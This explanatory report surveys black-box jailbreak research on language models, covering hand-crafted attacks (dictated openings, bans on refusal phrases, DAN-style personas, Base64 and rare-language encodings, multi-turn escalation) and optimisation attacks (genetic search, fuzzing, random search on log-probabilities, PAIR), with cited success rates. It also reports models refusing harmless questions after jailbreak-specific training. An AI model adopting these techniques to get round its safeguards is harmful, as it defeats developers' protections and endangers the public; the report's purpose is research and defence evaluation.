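# Black-box jailbreak attacks: optimisation algorithms, hand-crafted instructions, and why both break when the model or its system prompt changes

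## What is a black-box jailbreak, and what can the attacker see?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a black-box jailbreak attack, the attacker sees only what the model's interface returns. This is usually a written reply, sometimes with a few numbers about it, and sometimes only a notice that the service has blocked the message. The attacker can't see the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone using a commercial chatbot is in this position. Some attackers write their jailbreaks by hand, usually as instructions around the harmful request. Others run an algorithm that proposes prompts, scores the results and keeps the better ones. Either way, the jailbreak is often short-lived. It may fail after the developer updates the model, or in another product built on the same model.

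### How a chat model receives a message

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a conversation must be converted into that form before the model can process it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains the conversion for programmers in its guide *Chat templates*. Software first stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model. A chat template then joins the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens, which mark where each message starts and which role it belongs to. In the guide's example, the system prompt asks for answers in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model receives both messages in a single sequence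 that ends with a marker opening the assistant's turn, and it continues by explaining, in pirate style, that helicopters are not food.

Templates differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Someone typing into a chat window normally sees none of this. The attacker's text is part of a longer sequence, and the operator can change the rest without telling anyone.

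The roles also determine which instructions take priority. In the format OpenAI published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, system messages outrank developer messages (which hold what most people call the system prompt), and both outrank user messages. The model learns this ranking by training on the format, so it has a strong tendency to follow it, but the software doesn't enforce it.

How much of the sequence an attacker can write depends on the product. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the parts an attacker might write: the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation (which the attacker may invent), the user's message, tool definitions and results, and follow-up messages. A programmer with direct access to a model may control several of these, while a visitor to a chatbot's website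 may control only the user's side of the conversation.

### Where refusals come from

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes three mechanisms that produced refusals in Grok 4. Safety training adjusted the weights so that the model tended to decline harmful requests. The system prompt added a written refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. Separate models, called safety classifiers, rejected whole classes of request, such as those about biological and chemical weapons. xAI found that Grok 4 reasoned explicitly over the written policy and refused far more harmful requests with it, but published no figure for the model without it. The most basic safeguard in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is likewise to "train and instruct" models to decline harmful requests.

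Other developers also combine several defences. OpenAI protected GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, with trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline abuse detection (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Some of the classifiers examine the model's internal activations as well as the text.

From outside, these layers can be hard to tell apart. A refusal may come from training or from a line in the system prompt, and a classifier can stop a message that the model would have answered. An attacker who gets past one layer may still be blocked by another.

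### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions that work against the intent of the user. For example, a web page's author might hide a line telling any AI system to reply in Latin. If a user then asks an assistant to summarise the page and it replies in Latin, the prompt injection has succeeded.

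xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that in one configuration, jailbreaks in the user's message drew answers to 1% of harmful queries, while 33% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark for the hijacking of tool-using models. A low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore poor evidence about the other.

### What each level of access allows an attacker to measure

Suppose a recipe website instructs its assistant, in the system prompt, to refuse questions about football, and a visitor wants the assistant to explain the offside rule. Let *x* be the visitor's prompt and *y* the opening words of the answer they want. The visitor wants to raise *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability the model assigns to *y* given *x*.

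**Weights and gradients.** With a copy of the model, the visitor has white-box access and can compute log *p*(*y* | *x*) exactly. The visitor can also compute its gradient, which estimates how that value would move if each token of the prompt changed, and use it to pick promising edits before trying them. This helps less than one might expect, because text is discrete and small changes of wording can have large effects. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. By their figures, GCG, the best-known of these attacks, needs about 256,000 queries to optimise one short suffix.

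Some interfaces return the probabilities of the tokens the model might produce. The attacker can't see the gradient but can use these probabilities to detect progress that isn't visible in the reply. For example, if the model refuses two prompts but one raises the probability of the opening words the attacker wants from 0.1% to 1%, that prompt is the better starting point for the next attempt.

An attacker who sees only the generated text must score each reply, often by asking a second language model to judge it. Flat refusals all score the same, so a search can stall when it gets nothing else. Hedged or partial answers, and refusals that state a reason, give the attacker more information to guide the search.

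A safety classifier may return only one bit per message, blocked or not blocked, which doesn't show how close the message came to the other verdict. By comparing many messages that differ slightly, an attacker can still roughly locate the boundary between blocked and allowed messages, but this takes many queries. Nasr and colleagues group this case with generated text because in both the attacker sees a final output without confidence scores, but the verdict carries much less information than text.

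Researchers define "black-box" differently. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker has no knowledge of next-token probabilities, and cites an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues as an example of what it excludes. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts that same attack as black-box. This report uses the broader definition, which lets the attacker use anything the interface returns. Under this definition, two "black-box" success rates can come from attacks that had quite different amounts of information.

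### Terms for describing an attack

If the visitor to the recipe assistant writes "This is for a quiz night" before the question, that sentence is a prefix. A fixed phrase after the question is a suffix. Neither has to make sense to a human reader, and search algorithms sometimes produce strings that do not.

A universal jailbreak works across many different requests. The number required is a matter of convention, and Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak transfers if it succeeds on a model or request it wasn't built for, such as when a prompt written for one site's assistant also works on another's.

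A static attack is fixed before the attacker sends it, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target. For example, an adaptive attacker might read a refusal and try a different excuse. An attack with several messages is still static if the attacker fixed them all in advance, as is one that has a language model reword the prompt once without seeing the target's reply. For Nasr and colleagues, an adaptive attacker must also design a strategy to counter the particular defence and put considerable resources into it.

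Attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of successful attempts divided by the total. An attack that obtains answers to 40 of 160 forbidden questions has an ASR of 25%. The rate also depends on how many responses are generated for each question and how they are judged. For one method, Chu and colleagues generated 50 responses to each question and counted a success if any of them was harmful, a more lenient test than they gave the other methods, which were allowed only one response. The automatic judges that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of the responses that human reviewers accepted as real jailbreaks, so a measured ASR can be well below the true one.

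xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the prompts it should have refused when tested with xAI's own collection of jailbreaks. The week the card came out, Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against the same model and found 63 universal ones. These results can both be correct, because the two teams used different attacks, questions and judges. An average over many attacks can also stay near zero while a few of them succeed most of the time, and someone planning a defence needs to know about those few.

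### Hand-crafted and optimised attacks as ends of a range

Chu and colleagues sort 17 attacks into six categories according to whether the attack changes the forbidden question and, if so, how it produces the new wording.

| Category | Where the attack comes from | Black-box attacks among those tested | Starts from an existing jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | Jailbreak prompts that people shared online | 3 of 3 | It is one |
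| Obfuscation-based | Encoding, a rarely used language, or harmless-looking synonyms | 4 of 4 | No |
| Heuristic-based | Mutation, random search or a genetic algorithm | 2 of 3 | Yes, in all three |
| Feedback-based | Revision guided by gradients or by scores | 2 of 4 | No |
| Fine-tuning-based | A model that the attacker trains to write jailbreaks | 1 of 2 | In one of the two |
| Generation-parameter-based | Changed sampling settings, with the question left alone | 0 of 1 | Not applicable |

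As the last column shows, all three heuristic methods begin with jailbreaks that people wrote, because the space of possible prompts is too large to search from nothing. In the genetic algorithms that Lu and colleagues describe, the attacker writes a pool of starting prompts, or seeds, then repeatedly selects the most promising, mutates them and tries the results on the target. An algorithm produces the final prompt, but much of its substance may still come from someone's post on an internet forum. Chu and colleagues found that the more successful the seeds are, the more successful the seeded method tends to be.

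Feedback-based methods rely less on borrowed prompts. In PAIR and TAP, the two black-box examples, a language model writes each new attempt based on the result of the last one, but a person still had to instruct the attacking model.

Hand-crafting a jailbreak is also a kind of search. A skilled attacker tries a wording, reads the reply, drops what failed and tries again. Nasr and colleagues describe human and automated attackers as following the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. For the human version, they ran a competition with over 500 participants.

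Some attacks are partly hand-crafted and partly automated. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, that combine into more than 100 million valid variants. Software drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500. People supplied the ideas in both sets, and both count as static because neither changed in response to the target.

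### What may survive a change: string, idea, procedure

When someone says that a jailbreak "still works" after an update, they may mean that the string, the idea or the procedure still works. The string is the exact text, such as "This is for a quiz night". The idea is the reason the text worked, here the pretence of a harmless purpose, which many other sentences could express. The procedure is whatever produced the string, whether an algorithm with a query budget or a person trying excuses until one succeeds.

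An attack's exact string, the idea behind it and the procedure that found it can fail separately. A developer can block a string by training on it or adding it to a filter's examples, but the same idea may still work in other words. Timm and colleagues expected verbatim public prompts to do worse because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuilt the underlying mechanisms in fresh wording. They did not test that expectation. An idea can also stop working while the procedure remains useful, if running the same search again finds a different weakness.

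Two tests distinguish these claims. A replay test sends old, unchanged attack prompts to a new version or configuration of the model. A fresh-search test runs the whole attack method again on that version, with a comparable budget of queries, or of hours for a human attacker. OpenAI used both kinds before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which are replays, and new rounds of automated attacks with the company's latest internal tools.

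A failed replay shows only that the old strings no longer work, and Nasr and colleagues object to defence evaluations that rely on this test alone. Two prompt-injection defences illustrate the problem. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. They held the ASR to as little as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but a search run against each defence pushed it above 95%. A fresh search that finds nothing is better evidence of safety, but only for the method used and the amount of searching done.

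## How do hand-crafted instruction attacks work?

A hand-crafted jailbreak either adds instructions around the harmful request or puts the request into a form that the model can still understand but is less likely to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the usual explanation of why this works, which is that safety training fails in two ways, called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

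### Competing objectives

In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on. In outline, training maximises

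reward − β × (distance from the base model) − γ × (loss on pretraining text)

The reward is high for replies that human raters would prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. The other two terms penalise the model for drifting from what it learned in pretraining, and β and γ set the size of those penalties. The model therefore learns a compromise between safety and its pretrained behaviour, so an attacker can look for prompts that a refusal would be very unlikely to follow.

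The recipe website's assistant has instructions to refuse questions about football. A visitor might ask it to start its reply with a cheerful promise to help and then explain the offside rule. Because the promise is harmless in itself, the model's training in following instructions makes the model more likely to write it. After the promise, pretraining makes an explanation more likely, because people who have just promised to help rarely refuse in the next sentence.

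### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may have learned to read a cipher or a rare language without ever seeing an example of a refusal in it. When a harmful request is written that way, the model understands it and answers, because its refusal training doesn't generalise to that kind of text.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) models this gap with artificial data. Its safety training left out certain task words but included an equivalent for each with the same function. A real counterpart would be a request that the model has learned to refuse in English but not in another language.

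Both causes are hypotheses. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) trained their systems, so they tested them indirectly by using them to design attacks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic still cite this explanation in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), but it may not cover everything. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a group for weak adversarial robustness, meaning sensitivity to specially constructed inputs, and another for mixed attacks.

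### The 2023 experiment

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the developers could already have trained against them. They labelled every reply by hand and counted any harmful, on-topic answer as a success, without grading its accuracy or usefulness.

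| Method | Failure it mainly exploits | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent unchanged | None | 3% | 0% |
| Dictated opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Rules against refusing | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| AIM, a persona prompt shared online | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
| Request for an encyclopaedia article | Mismatched generalisation | 38% | 0% |
| Base64 encoding | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
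| Five techniques combined | Both | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | Both | 100% | 100% |

Most of the simple techniques worked on a minority of requests, but combinations of them worked on nearly all. To check that the result didn't depend on the 32 requests, the researchers tried three of the strongest attacks on 317 others that they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks. The five-part combination succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3.

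The Claude results also show that training against one type of attack can largely block it while leaving the model vulnerable to others. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the AIM persona, which worked on three-quarters of the requests with GPT-4, failed on all of them with Claude. Wei and colleagues report that every role-play attack on Claude had a success rate of zero, but their results show that one persona prompt, which also demanded a rant, succeeded on 9% of requests. The training also made Claude refuse too much. Under the role-play prompts, it refused even a harmless question whose answer was "a unicorn". Other approaches still worked, and at least one attack succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

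### The main types of attack

An attacker can ask the model to begin its reply with particular words, chosen so that a refusal would read oddly after them. When Wei and colleagues replaced an agreeable opening with a plain greeting, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%.

A related method forbids phrases common in refusals, such as apologies, disclaimers and the words that tend to introduce them. This lowers the probability of the tokens that normally start a refusal, and once the model has started an answer instead, its pretraining makes it more likely to finish. When researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies, the attack never succeeded. Style rules can have a similar effect. A model trained to refuse in formal prose may struggle to refuse if the user bans long words.

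Personas combine several of these methods. The attacker describes a character who has no restrictions and asks the model to answer as that character. The most famous is DAN, short for "do anything now". Asking a model to play a character is normally legitimate, and a label with the character's name at the start of each answer also works as a dictated opening. Yu, Liu and colleagues tested changes to one such prompt in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024). Renaming the model's character made little difference. Removing either the description of the character as immoral or the insistence that it never refuse cut the success rate by almost half.

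Other attackers hide the request in a story, an imagined world or a document, or simply claim a respectable purpose, such as research. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes such claims under competing objectives because they strengthen the case for helping. Wei and colleagues class requests for website articles under mismatched generalisation, reasoning that safety training had probably not covered that kind of writing. A fictional framing can plausibly exploit both weaknesses. Researchers have since tested verse and fake policy files on many models.

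Encodings are the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. Base64, which rewrites data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, worked on about a third of requests with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand it, and 91% of its replies were unclear. Better models can therefore be open to attacks that weaker ones can't read. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 when they applied 28 jailbreak templates, 19 of them based on ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. This was partly because larger models could decode ciphers that Haiku couldn't.

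Rare languages work in the same way. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate and sent the results to GPT-4. The English originals succeeded less than 1% of the time, the Zulu versions 53% and the Scots Gaelic versions 43%. The much-quoted figure of 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any one of four rare languages. Counted the same way, the success rate for a group of widely used languages was 11%. Developers have since extended their safeguards to more languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), one recent safety classifier covers 17 languages and another 119, but much of the multilingual training data is machine-translated English, and protection remains uneven.

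Gradual escalation spreads the attack over several messages. In Crescendo, introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), the attacker begins with an innocuous question on a related topic and repeatedly asks the model to build on what it has just written. The attacker may never state the harmful goal outright. The paper compares this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one.

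Wei and colleagues left multi-message attacks as an open question, so the link to their two causes is less direct. Competing objectives may explain these attacks, because a reply that continues the conversation fits the earlier text better than a sudden refusal. There is also evidence for mismatched generalisation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that models tend to represent Crescendo conversations internally as benign, and that the model's own earlier replies contribute to this. The attack generally still worked when the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a single message, so separate turns may not be essential. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, still leaves open whether they work because of how they distribute the harmful intent or because of the accumulated context.

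### Why the instructions go before or after the request

Yu and colleagues describe a typical attack as a jailbreak prompt *p* followed by a harmful question *q*, where *p* need not mention the subject of *q*. Putting the instructions first lets the attacker establish a character, a scene or a set of rules before the model reaches the question. Instructions placed after the question are the last thing the model reads from the user before replying, which suits demands about how the reply should begin. Some prompts put instructions in both places. Wei and colleagues repeated their rules after the request, and Yu and colleagues found that repeating the key demands helped.

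Either position leaves the question intact, so the attacker can replace it with another. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) includes this in its definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires that the attacker can insert any harmful request into a template by a simple procedure, without further help from a person or an AI system. Once a skilled author has written the template, anyone can copy and paste it. Encoding attacks also require the attacker to encode the question, which free software can do.

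Even writing a new prompt took little expertise on the models of 2023. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people, half of them self-described novices, to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5. Most of the novices (39 of 46) started by asking for it directly, which never worked. Many then told the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. But novices went on to invent pretexts that worked, including some that weren't among the 448 community prompts the researchers had already catalogued. In one new pattern, the user claimed that the story would protect someone from harm, and every participant who tried it got at least one detailed answer. The experts still did better overall and were more likely to find several methods that worked.

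### How jailbreak prompts spread online

*Do Anything Now* (2023), by Shen, Chen and colleagues, is the largest early study of prompts in circulation. They collected 15,140 prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users had tagged or presented 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. To check those labels, three people independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

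The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks by wording. For each pair, they computed a similarity score from the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs that scored above a threshold and used a clustering algorithm to find densely connected groups. This produced 131 groups of similar prompts, which the paper calls communities. The method detects copying and editing, but two prompts that use the same idea in entirely different words would end up in different groups.

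About 90% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, prompts in these small groups appeared on two sources, came from two user accounts and circulated for 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on and modify the prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear.

The original DAN prompt and its close variants formed one of the larger groups. The first one in the data appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other Reddit sections and Discord about a month later. Prompts generally started on Reddit or Discord and took an average of 23 days to reach the websites, but from September 2023 the websites supplied about three-quarters of new jailbreaks. One group took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest the delay was deliberate, since members asked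 each other not to post the prompts publicly for fear of detection.

Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting prompts for more than 100 days. The prompts were long, averaging 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Length may not have helped much. Shen and colleagues found no significant relationship between length and success, while Yu and colleagues found a weak positive one in their own collection.

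Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large groups on 390 questions that OpenAI's policies disallowed. On GPT-3.5, the average success rate rose from 41% without a jailbreak to 69% with one. The starting figure is high because the model readily answered many of the questions, such as those about political lobbying. For questions about illegal activity, the rate rose from 5% to 52%. The best prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of these had been online for over 240 days.

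### Cheap to use, easy to recognise

Hand-crafted attacks need little equipment and few queries. Most of the successful attacks in Wei and colleagues' experiment worked without being adjusted in response to the model's replies, whereas GCG requires a long search. Yong and colleagues paid only two cents per 1,000 characters for translation. Most hand-crafted prompts are also readable, so another person can understand why one works and adapt it.

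Wu, Huang and colleagues argue in *ECHO* (2026) that human creativity limits the variety of hand-crafted attacks, and that developers can patch a fixed pattern once they have identified it. OpenAI may have done this within months of Wei and colleagues' experiment. When Yong and colleagues tried several of the same attacks on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, Base64 succeeded on 0.2% of requests, compared with 34% in the earlier experiment, and dictated openings succeeded on 2.5%, compared with 22%. The two studies used different requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the differences are large, and Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added defences. The AIM persona still worked on 56% of requests.

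A defence that recognises a jailbreak prompt's pattern may block it regardless of the request inside. After OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 in November 2023, most of the community prompts that Shen and colleagues had tested stopped working. The model refused even the question "what is the result of 1 + 1" when it was attached to these prompts. It appeared to be reacting to the jailbreak prompt rather than the question, as Claude v1.3 appeared to do in the unicorn example.

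Attackers can respond by rephrasing the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues translated them into Chinese and back, had a language model reword them, or introduced typing errors. The average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best single prompt's rate rose from 48% to as much as 86%. Rewording therefore recovered much of the success lost after the update, though the average stayed well below the 69% measured on the older version.

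Encodings give a similar result. Huang and colleagues tried 11 published encoding attacks on a standard set of 320 harmful requests. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at least one attack worked for only 21% of the requests. They then wrote a template that teaches the model a new, randomly generated code within the conversation. With up to 20 codes allowed per request, the template succeeded for 86%. The larger number of attempts accounts for some of the difference, but the comparison suggests that the developer had dealt with familiar codes better than with the general method of hiding a request in code.

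Attackers can also combine old techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* proposes that methods a model resists individually may succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the model's safety training. The universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues assembled at random for Grok 4.5 are consistent with this explanation.

Safety classifiers make rephrasing harder, because the new wording has to get past them too. Most of the templates that Zhu and colleagues tested came from experienced attackers, yet most had a success rate near zero against the classifier that Anthropic had deployed to block dangerous biology. But one template got past it in 84% of attempts on two of the three protected models, and some elaborate ciphers did so in between 52% and 92% of attempts, though they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The researchers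 used only 25 harmful requests and didn't modify the templates, so these figures don't show how well the templates would have done if their writers had been able to revise them against this classifier.

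## How do optimisation attacks search without seeing inside the model?

An optimisation attack automates the trial and error of writing a jailbreak by hand. The methods differ mainly in which part of the prompt they change and how much they can learn from each reply.

### The four-step loop

Nasr and colleagues break the search into four steps: propose, score, select and update. The algorithm proposes candidate prompts and scores each one by sending it to the target and examining the result. It selects the better candidates and updates whatever it uses to produce new ones. Depending on the method, that may be a pool of prompts, an attacking model's notes on its earlier attempts, or that model's weights.

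As a harmless example, suppose the recipe website's system prompt tells the assistant to finish every answer with "Enjoy your meal", and a visitor wants an answer that ends with the word "umbrella". Asking directly fails, so the visitor's program tries ten prompts about soup. Nine answers are ordinary, but one includes a joke about umbrellas just before the usual ending. The program scores each prompt by how close "umbrella" comes to the end of the answer, giving this one 4 out of 10 and the others 0. It keeps the best prompt, writes ten variations and tries again, until an answer ends with "umbrella" or the visitor runs out of queries.

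If the program could only record whether the answer ended with "umbrella", all ten prompts would have scored 0, and it would have had no basis for keeping the one that produced the joke. Much of the work in designing these attacks is finding a more informative score.

Nasr and colleagues used a similar target to test StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced a fixed phrase instead of its proper answer. A program can check for an exact phrase, whereas deciding whether a reply gives harmful help requires a judge, usually another language model.

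### What the search maximises

Let *r* be the request, *M* the target model and *s* its system prompt. The search looks for the prompt *p* that maximises

E[ *J*(*r*, *y*) ], where *y* is a reply drawn from *M*(*s*, *p*)

*J* is the judge's score for the reply. E is the expected value, or average, of that score, since a model can reply differently each time to the same prompt. To find a universal jailbreak, the attacker also averages over many requests.

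Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) define the goal more simply in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* as finding any prompt whose reply the judge accepts. This defines success, but most searches need a graded score to reach it.

The search can change the prompt *p*, but the model *M* and system prompt *s* stay fixed, so each score describes how one model behaved under one system prompt. Unless the attacker includes other models or system prompts in the average, the objective does not favour prompts that would also work elsewhere.

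The judge's mistakes can also mislead the search. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but it wrongly counted as jailbreaks 16% of the replies that the experts had rejected. The researchers chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, because its rate for this error was only 7%. But it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so a search that relies on it may discard a working prompt and keep searching.

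A search keeps whatever scores well, so it can also exploit a flawed score. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacker found that repeating a string many times made the model more likely to echo it. This raised the score, but it reflected a general tendency of language models and revealed very little about StruQ. The researchers therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Genetic search

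Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, searched for a suffix with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The search starts from random tokens and uses no human-written jailbreaks, unlike the heuristic methods Chu and colleagues tested.

Each member of the population is a sequence of tokens. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks two members at random and takes the one with the higher score. Two parents then swap everything after a randomly chosen point to produce two children, and the algorithm replaces some of the children's tokens at random. The best fifth of each generation survives unchanged, so a good suffix isn't lost.

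The attacker sees only text, so the algorithm needs some way to turn a reply into a number. Lapid and colleagues used an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If **a** is the vector for the reply and **b** is the vector for a sentence that agrees to help, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

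cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Two refusals with different wording will usually get slightly different scores, so the search has something to follow before any attack has worked.

This takes many queries. The researchers wanted a universal suffix, so they tried each candidate on 50 requests. Over 100 generations, with populations of 10, 20 or 30, that took 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 queries.

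The average success rates on requests that the search hadn't used were between 94% and 99% for two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. These figures need caution because Lapid and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it began with a particular agreeable phrase and contained none of a short list of refusals, without anyone judging whether the content was harmful. They had also instructed the models to use that phrase whenever they knew the answer. One of the successes printed in the paper answers a request about poisoning a water supply with what reads like advice on garden pests.

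*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes this method as a black-box version of GCG, the gradient attack. Researchers are still developing it, and *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) also applies a genetic algorithm to suffixes.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many random or altered inputs until something breaks. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin et al., 2023) adapted it to jailbreaks. The program starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates, each with a gap for the harmful question. It picks a template, alters it, inserts a question and sends the result to the target. If a judge classes the attack as successful, the program adds the new template to the pool.

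Ordinary fuzzers make random changes to data, which would turn a written template into nonsense. GPTFuzzer instead uses a language model to make the changes. The model can write a new template in the same style, combine two templates, add material, shorten the text or rephrase it. When the researchers tested each type of change alone, combining two templates worked best, but using all five types worked better still.

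The program also has to decide which template to alter next. If it always chose the most successful so far, it might miss a better one that it had hardly tried. A standard solution gives each template the score

*r̄* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

where *r̄* is the template's average success, *n* is how often the program has chosen it, *N* is the total number of rounds and *c* sets the balance between the two parts. The second part is large for templates that the program has rarely chosen. Yu, Lin and colleagues found that this rule still concentrated too much on the descendants of early successes. Their own version organises the templates as a family tree, sometimes returns to an ancestor and gives smaller rewards to long lines of descent. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template found this way worked on 60% of questions, compared with 55% under the standard rule and 37% when the program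 chose at random.

For 46 of the 100 test questions, none of the 77 original templates worked on that model. The researchers allowed GPTFuzzer up to 500 queries for each of these questions and varied the templates it started from.

| Starting templates | Questions answered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| The five most successful | 46 of 46 | 22 |
| Only those that had never worked on this model | 21 of 46 | 359 |

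Good starting templates made the search about eight times faster. The last row shows that a template can fail on every question and still contain an idea that works after some editing, so a defender who sees old templates fail can't conclude that the ideas in them are harmless. GPTFuzzer is weaker at finding new ideas, and the GPTFuzzer paper acknowledges that its templates often share the structure of the ones it started with.

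GPTFuzzer's judge outputs only yes or no. When searching for a universal template, the program gets a graded score by trying each candidate on all 100 questions and counting the yes results. A budget of 50,000 queries is enough to test 500 candidates. The best one worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 20% for the best human-written template.

### Random search on output probabilities

If the interface returns token probabilities, the attacker can use a much simpler method. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, added a suffix to a handwritten template. In each round, their program randomly changed a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix and kept the change only if it raised the log-probability of an agreeable first word in the model's reply. A run lasted up to 10,000 rounds.

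The first word of the reply is a convenient target because its position is fixed. Its probability can also rise while the model is still refusing, so the program can build on many small gains.

Much depends on where the search starts. The researchers found that it helps to solve an easy request first and start the search for a harder one from the resulting suffix, which they call self-transfer. They tested the method on 50 harmful requests and counted a success only if GPT-4, as judge, scored the reply 10 out of 10. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the template alone never worked, adding random search raised the success rate to about half, and adding self-transfer raised it to 100%.

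The handwritten template also mattered. With GPT-4o, the standard template had a success rate of 0%, and adding random search made little difference. A template customised for GPT-4o reached 72% by itself and 100% with random search and self-transfer. In this attack, then, a person finds roughly the right approach and the algorithm improves on it.

Hosted models made the search harder. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, although the template could usually get the desired word onto that list. These values also varied when the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, even with settings meant to remove randomness, so a change to the suffix could appear to help by chance. Anthropic didn't return probabilities, which ruled out this kind of search on Claude, so the researchers used other methods, such as sending Claude suffixes they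 had found on GPT-4.

### Attacker models that rewrite the prompt

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method by Chao and colleagues, replaces random changes with rewrites by a second language model. This attacker model receives a goal and advice on persuasion, then writes a prompt. The target replies, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. If it didn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and verdict, and writes a suggested improvement and a new prompt. The whole exchange stays in the attacker model's context, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

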